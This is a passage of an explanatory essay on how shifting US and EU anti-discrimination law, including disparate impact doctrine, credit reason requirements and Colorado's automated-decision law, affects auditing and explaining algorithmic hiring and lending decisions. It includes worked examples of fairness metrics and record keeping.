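The opinion is hardest to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the lower courts had found no intention to discriminate. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Office also presumes that a high school graduation requirement is job-related, which was one of the two requirements the Court rejected. Congress also said in the 1991 Act that it meant to restore the idea of business necessity from *Griggs* and other cases before 1989. A standard that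 requires only that a practice be rational or helpful looks more lenient than that.

### Whom the opinion binds

According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's briefing *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the opinion binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, though other agencies customarily follow the Office's advice. Courts don't have to follow that advice. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, notes that the opinion leaves Title VII unchanged and that workers can still sue over disparate impact themselves. In *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the opinion's arguments to appear in future challenges to disparate impact under Title VII.

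The EEOC had already been withdrawing from these cases. The Office of Rep. Bobby Scott, a Democratic critic of the agency, cites reports from September 2025 that it would end investigations based solely on disparate impact. On 29 June 2026, the EEOC (2026) voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which had protected employers who took race or sex into account to improve opportunities for minorities and women. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by citing good-faith reliance on them. An employer that had adjusted its model's scores by race to close a gap would be more exposed to liability than before.

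The opinion did not rescind the separate hiring guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review describes the EEOC's July plan to rescind them as a statement of intent, and the law firm Seyfarth advised at the time that existing requirements stayed in effect. The government went further in federal hiring. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the federal personnel office dropped the guidelines from its rules on 31 July, but agencies must still use selection methods that relate to the job.

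The credit rule is in force while a court considers a challenge to it. Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog for financial lawyers, reports that housing groups and two firms sued the CFPB in May 2026 but didn't ask the court to block the rule temporarily. The two sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027. Since 2024, judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading, so the CFPB's view may not prevail. According to the blog, the case could reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

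Even if the rule survives, a refused borrower may have other claims. NCLC says that the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims about mortgages, and that states such as California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that lending with unequal effects may break state law. The same model could therefore be lawful for car loans under the federal regulation but still be open to challenge when used for mortgages, or for car loans in New York.

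### The case against Workday

The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, relies on disparate impact. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and got none. In July 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. She accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated some rejections to it. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley applied, which made it plausible that software had rejected him.

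In May 2025, the judge allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. The judge considered the effect of Workday's recommendation system a question the applicants had in common, although Workday had argued that employers use its tools differently and that applicants have different qualifications. These rulings decided who may bring which claims. To prove that the software disadvantages older people, the applicants will still need evidence about how the tools score people and what employers do with the scores.

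The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not cover the age claim, because the Office excludes age discrimination on the ground that age distinctions don't face the same constitutional scrutiny as racial ones. The age law also has its own defence, which lets an employer rely on a reasonable factor other than age. An explanation that a model prefers recent graduates because their skills are current might satisfy that defence, if the jobs required current skills and the model did prefer those graduates for that reason.

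### Bias as ideology

In July 2025, President Trump signed another executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which gives bias a different official meaning. Under the order, large language models that federal agencies buy must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as such a dogma.

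One of the order's examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and of America's founders. The truthfulness principle resembles part of the case for difference awareness, since a model that produces equal numbers where history was unequal gives a wrong answer. But the order goes well beyond accuracy, because its description of the forbidden ideology includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If a model explained a lending gap by citing systemic racism, the explanation could itself count as a biased output.

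Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. To prove a breach, an investigator would need to know what the developer intended, perhaps from its instructions to the model or its guidance for the people who rate answers. A gap between groups would not prove intent. The order allows companies to comply by disclosing material such as these instructions and guidance, and tells agencies, where practicable, to avoid demanding a model's parameters. These disclosures would help explain what the developer wanted, but alignment can also change a model's hiring decisions in ways nobody planned.

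### Reasons owed to the person refused

An applicant may be entitled to reasons even if she has no claim of discrimination. American lenders that refuse an applicant must give her the principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. NCLC lists this requirement among the parts of Regulation B that the 2026 rule did not change.

The official commentary on the regulation requires something close to faithfulness. A lender that uses a scoring system must give the factors that actually lowered the applicant's score, even if their connection with repayment is unclear to her. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. But the lender may name a factor such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against her, and according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

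The commentary also accepts more than one way to identify the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose a lender's pass mark is 80 points:

| | Income | Postcode | Credit history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 20 | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| Average of people who barely passed | 25 | 20 | 35 | 80 |
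| Average of all applicants | 38 | 22 | 35 | 95 |

Compared with people who barely passed, she lost 10 points on postcode and 5 on income, so postcode comes first. Compared with all applicants, she lost 12 on postcode and 18 on income, so income comes first. Both lists describe the model accurately. They differ because they compare her with different groups, much as SHAP's results depend on the average it starts from.

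From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require reasons for decisions in more areas. The law, SB 26-189, covers education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). If an organisation's system materially influences a decision in one of these areas and the result is adverse, the organisation must send the person a plain-language description of the system's role within 30 days. The person can also ask for their personal data, correct factual errors and request a meaningful human review.

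The law also requires developers to tell the organisations that use their systems about material changes, and both must keep compliance records for at least three years. But these records need not include a working copy of the old model, so an applicant may still be unable to find out whether last year's version would have accepted her. The law also gives her no new right to sue. The state's attorney general enforces it, and until 2030 must give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation if a fix seems possible.

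SB 26-189 replaced a 2024 law, SB 24-205, that dealt with group differences more directly. The older law required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. Users also had to assess their systems for the risk of discrimination. The summary of the new law lists no equivalent duty. Someone refused a loan will still learn about the system's role, but the lender may no longer have to do an assessment that could reveal a difference between groups.

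European law gives individuals a stronger claim to understand a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

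A counterfactual explanation can tell someone what income would have changed the decision but omit that people elsewhere needed a lower income. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on each side.

The ruling interprets the EU's data protection law and concerns automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision has a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying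 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until as late as 2 December 2027. The proposal did not list Article 86 among the delayed provisions, but Article 86 depends on that classification.

### Many true letters can hide a gap

Suppose the lender with 1,000 applicants in each group refuses 440 people in A and 560 in B, and tells each of them that their income was too low. All 1,000 letters may be true. Each person learns something about her own refusal, but none of them can tell from her letter that B received 120 more refusals than A, because a lender with no gap between the groups could have sent the same wording.

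Someone who collected all the letters could learn more. If postcode was the main reason in 50 letters to A and 200 to B, the lender refused 5% of applicants in A and 20% in B mainly because of where they lived. That would be a good reason to investigate postcodes, but it wouldn't show how much of the gap they caused. Some of those 200 people may have earned too little to get a loan wherever they lived. To find out, an investigator would have to run the model again with different postcodes.

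The investigator also needs to know who belongs to which group. Regulation B generally prohibits American lenders from asking about race, except where the law requires them to record it, as with many mortgages. Analysts therefore often estimate race from names and addresses. Some commenters on the CFPB's rule asked the agency to clarify whether lenders can legally use such estimates to check their own compliance.

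An explanation of the gap would be just as incomplete for an individual. Proving that postcodes caused 8 of the 12 points in the interview example does not show that a particular applicant would have got an interview if postcodes had not been used, because she may have done badly on the skills test.

Individual reasons are more useful as evidence of disparate treatment. If an employer's stated reason is false, an American court may infer that the employer was hiding discrimination. The two applications in which Claude Sonnet 4 judged the same debt-to-income ratio in opposite ways would raise that suspicion. But a company could give a false reason without trying to hide anything if it copied the reason from an unreliable post-hoc method, so a court would need to know how the company produced the letter.

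## When model and standard have both changed, which change altered the verdict?

A bank may replace its model in the same year that a regulator replaces the standard. The lender with 1,000 applicants from each group had an approval ratio of 0.79, so it failed the four-fifths rule, but its error rates were equal. Suppose it now updates its model, and the same 2,000 people apply again:

| | Group A | Group B |
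|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 480 (80%) | 360 (90%) |
| Would repay, refused | 120 | 40 |
| Would not repay, approved | 40 (10%) | 120 (20%) |
| Would not repay, refused | 360 | 480 |
| All approved | 520 | 480 |

The update looks like a success. The new model gets 1,680 decisions right, up from 1,600, and approves 52% of A and 48% of B, a ratio of 0.92. But its error rates are no longer equal:

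| | Four-fifths rule | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Fails (0.79) | Passes |
| New model | Passes (0.92) | Fails |

Group A now has the complaint, because the lender refuses 20% of the good borrowers in A and only 10% of those in B. Kitagawa's formula splits the new gap of 4 points like this:

characteristics: 0.85 × (0.6 − 0.4) + 0.15 × (0.4 − 0.6) = 0.14

treatment: 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.10

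Different repayment rates add 14 points to the gap, and different treatment of people with the same outcome reduces it by 10. Repayment rates added only 12 points with the old model; they add more now because the new model separates good borrowers from bad ones more sharply. "Treatment" is only an arithmetic term here. The model may not receive anyone's group as an input, and the 10 points could come from a feature that predicts repayment differently in groups A and B.

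Now suppose that the regulator replaced the four-fifths rule with equal error rates in the same year. Both last year's audit and this year's find the lender biased, but last year's complaint came from group B and concerned a gap that repayment rates explain, while this year's comes from group A and concerns the model's mistakes. Anyone who compares only the verdicts will wrongly conclude that the lender has done nothing about its original bias. Approving more of the good borrowers in B would make the new problem worse. If the regulator had switched the standards in the opposite order, both audits would have cleared the lender, which would have been just as misleading.

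Neither change on its own accounts for the second verdict, because the new model would have passed under the old standard and the old model would have passed under the new one. The Shapley value, which averages each change's effect over both possible orders, doesn't help here. If "biased" counts as 1 and "not biased" as 0, updating the model changes the verdict by −1 when it happens first and by +1 when it happens after the change of standard. The model's share is therefore zero, and so is the standard's. Because these shares suggest that neither change had any effect, an auditor should instead report all four results, one for each combination of model and standard.

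### Changing one thing at a time

To fill in such a table for a real lender, an investigator can:

1. run the old and new models on the same applicants and judge both by the same standard, so that any difference comes from the model
2. judge each model's decisions by both standards, so that any difference comes from the standard
3. repeat this with last year's applicants and this year's, so that any difference comes from the people who applied.

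The third comparison matters because a change in the applicants can cancel the effect of a change in the model or produce the same effect. If the factory closes and the share of B who would repay drops from 40% to 30%, the new model approves 41% of B, and the ratio falls back to 0.79. The old model had the same ratio before the closure, but for a different reason. A bi-factual explanation, which compares two versions of a model, would not show this unless it also covered the applicants.

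Each result needs a date for the standard as well as for the model. Colorado has passed a law that sets such a date for the format of workforce statistics. *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein, 2026) explains that, from July 2027, certain employers with at least 100 workers must send the state the figures they used to report on the federal EEO-1 form. They must use the format that existed on 1 March 2026, even if the federal government abolishes the form.

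The investigator should also record findings of fact separately from the verdict. For the American bank with the postcode rule, one finding might be that the model in use that summer refused an application it would have approved with a different postcode. The verdict depends on whether the investigator applies the federal credit rules in force before 21 July 2026 or those in force since. If a court strikes down the new rules, only the verdict will need rewriting.

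### A standard also decides what gets recorded

Separating facts from verdicts is harder than this suggests, because people tend to collect the facts that the current standard calls for. The four-fifths rule, for example, requires only the number of applicants and approvals in each group. A lender that kept only those totals could not work out whether its old model had equal error rates.

The EEO-1 form shows how this has affected real data. According to the EEOC (2026), the form introduced in 1966 asked employers to count workers in four "minority" groups and did not track anyone else's race. By the late 1970s, it covered all employees. In 2005, the agency announced that it preferred employers to ask workers their race rather than judge by appearance, and it added a category for people of two or more races. A change in a group's share of jobs around that time could therefore be due to how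 workers were counted rather than who was hired. The EEOC has never used its power to require similar reports about disability, so the forms can't show whether disabled workers fared worse.

The same agency proposed in July 2026 to abolish the reports. It argued that they may encourage employers to discriminate to correct apparent imbalances, that collecting racial data from every large employer may be unconstitutional, and that it does not need the data to enforce the law. It would still request records when investigating a particular complaint. It voted on 8 December to drop the requirement, according to the Associated Press (2026). If a later government decides that unequal results matter, it will have no such federal figures for the years in between.

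A true finding stays true when the standard changes, but the new standard may require findings that nobody made. The best protection is to record somewhat more than the current standard needs and to state which comparisons the data cannot support.

### What someone would need to explain an old decision

An investigator who wants to explain a refusal years later needs five kinds of record:

| Record | What it makes possible |
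|---|---|
| The model's parameters, version and numerical format | Running the same model again |
| The application as the model received it | Changing one fact and checking whether the decision changes |
| Prompts, settings and the output of any tools | Reproducing a language model's decision |
| The other applicants, with their groups and later outcomes | Recalculating gaps and the averages that SHAP starts from |
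| The standard, with its date and any threshold | Reaching the original verdict again |

The model's version number is not enough to identify what changed in the system. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that changes in how a system prepares data, in its thresholds or in other software it relies on can alter its outputs even if nobody retrains the model. They add that information about an update may be of no use because it is scattered across departments, arrives too late or is too technical for the person who needs it.

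A bank that built its own model can store all of this, but one that rents a language model depends on the developer. OpenAI usually gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but preview versions may get only two weeks. It plans to retire the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1, one of the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested for unverbalized biases, on 14 January 2027. Customers' fine-tuned versions are retired with the model they came from, although some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after the shutdown. OpenAI also scheduled a service that stored customers' prompts to close on 30 November 2026, so a bank that saved every application but left its prompts there could lose part of the record.

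Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a model is retired and acknowledges that retirement cuts researchers off from models they need for comparative studies. In early 2026 it guaranteed access to Claude Sonnet 4, the model in the religion experiment, only until 14 May. However, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says the company will store the parameters of every publicly released model for at least as long as it exists. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything seen at other AI labs.

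Storing a retired model keeps a later investigation possible, but outsiders also need access to the model to carry one out. Anthropic has made an exception for Claude Opus 3 by keeping it available after retiring it in January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still chat with the model and researchers can request API access, but Anthropic doesn't promise the same for every model.

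Legal duties to keep records cover only some of the list, and some of those duties may end. Seyfarth's *EEOC Votes 2-1 to Advance Proposal Rescinding EEO-1 and Related Reports* (2026) notes that the proposal to rescind the workforce reports also covered the record-keeping rules tied to them. Employers have a separate duty to keep records under the hiring guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. DirectEmployers (2026) reports that in June the government extended its approval of that record-keeping, unchanged, until 30 June 2029. But Constangy's *The Big Ten* reports that the EEOC plans to rescind those requirements along with the guidelines, so they may end sooner. Colorado's compliance records help to establish what happened, as do the technical documentation and logs that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, but these records don't by themselves let an applicant test the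 effect of a different postcode.

### Reasons not to keep everything

A developer could keep old models in storage and restore one when a court or regulator needs it. Cost is a good argument against keeping every old model running, since Anthropic says that the expense and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. It is a much weaker argument against storing them, which Anthropic describes as a low-cost step.

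Privacy is a more serious objection. To explain fully why it refused one woman, the bank would have to keep the incomes, addresses and debts of thousands of other people, perhaps for years. It could keep a random sample instead, but a small sample can't reliably detect a small gap. With 1,000 people from each group, the margin of error on a gap of 4 points would be about 4.4 points either way. With 10,000 from each, it would be about 1.4 points.

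The records also need to show who belongs to which group. American lenders generally may not ask about race, but employers have more freedom to do so. Paretti and colleagues advise employers who collect such data to make answering voluntary, to keep the answers away from anyone making employment decisions, and to have lawyers oversee any audit so that the results are legally privileged. Privilege protects the employer, but it could also prevent a rejected applicant from seeing evidence that supports her complaint. An independent body could hold the group data and run the comparisons, so that neither the employer's managers nor the applicants would see anyone's answers.

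### Justifying decisions instead of explaining them

Some philosophers think this effort has the wrong aim. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that an institution can use a model nobody understands, as long as the model is reliable and the institution can justify what it does with it. They base this on the difference between an explanation, which should give motivating reasons (those that move someone to act), and a justification, which needs only normative reasons (those that count in favour of the act).

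They argue that methods like LIME and SHAP are supposed to give motivating reasons but don't. A linear approximation can match a curved function near one point but not everywhere, so the weights that explain one applicant's refusal may not hold for the next applicant. They also don't think trust requires understanding. Doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully knowing how it works, because trials and regulators have shown that it is safe and effective. A transparent process can also be unfair. Nobody would trust an organ-allocation algorithm that openly penalised patients who drove red sports cars.

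Babic and colleagues would review decisions the way an appeals court does. An American appeals judge asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons, and does not try to discover what motivated the trial judge. They apply this to a queue of 100 people waiting for kidneys. The 50 Black patients are in their twenties and healthy apart from their kidneys, the 50 white patients are in their fifties and in poor health, and the algorithm has put all the white patients first. Tom, a Black patient, is in 57th place. They argue that he deserves a moral justification for his position, which might refer to his need, his chances of surviving and the fairness of the process. They doubt that anyone could give one in this extreme case.

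This approach would suit the lender in some ways. To justify the new model, the lender would have to explain why it is acceptable to approve 90% of the good borrowers in B but only 80% of those in A. Critics could judge that explanation from the table of outcomes without knowing the model's parameters, and after an update the lender would need only a new table and a new argument.

However, the reasons behind a decision are hard to ignore. In another of the paper's examples, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. Babic and colleagues say that the policy may still be sound if the white patients really are sicker, but perhaps not if the hospital has more trouble recognising illness in Black patients. To justify the policy, the hospital therefore has to explain the gap in refusal rates. In the paper's defence,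 the hospital could do this by checking its diagnoses against what later happened to the patients, without examining how the model works internally.

A second difficulty comes from the paper's example of acceptable moral reasoning, the principle that Tom's race or religion should never enter into the decision, whatever the consequences. Judging whether the decision was a good one can't show whether the model followed this principle. A bank may have excellent grounds to refuse an applicant with heavy debts even if the model refused the application because of a sentence about religion. The comparison with judges has the same weakness, and the paper concedes that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal. The influence of religion on a loan decision seems closer to a bribe than to an ordinary quirk of judgement.

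Justifications are also easy to produce. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, judged the same debt-to-income ratio in opposite ways. Babic and colleagues admit that institutions can invent justifications, but argue that even a false one puts a claim on record that others can challenge. They are right, but the applicant can challenge it only if she has something to compare it with.

Paired applications can supply that comparison. They don't rely on a simplified copy of the model, so the criticism of LIME and SHAP doesn't apply to them. The result is a factual finding about influence, and the moral argument that Babic and colleagues want can then address whether that influence is acceptable.

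Suppose the hospital, embarrassed by the racial imbalance among its flu patients, switches halfway through from treating the sickest to treating the poorest. The patients it has treated may then be racially balanced overall, but Babic and colleagues hold that it should at least disclose the switch and its reason, which may itself need justifying. The same demand fits the lender with two models, which could defend its old model by citing equal error rates and its new one by citing a ratio of 0.92. Both defences would be accurate, and the lender would never have to admit to bias. If it had to disclose that it had changed its standard, group A could ask why equal error rates stopped mattering just when the lender stopped achieving them.
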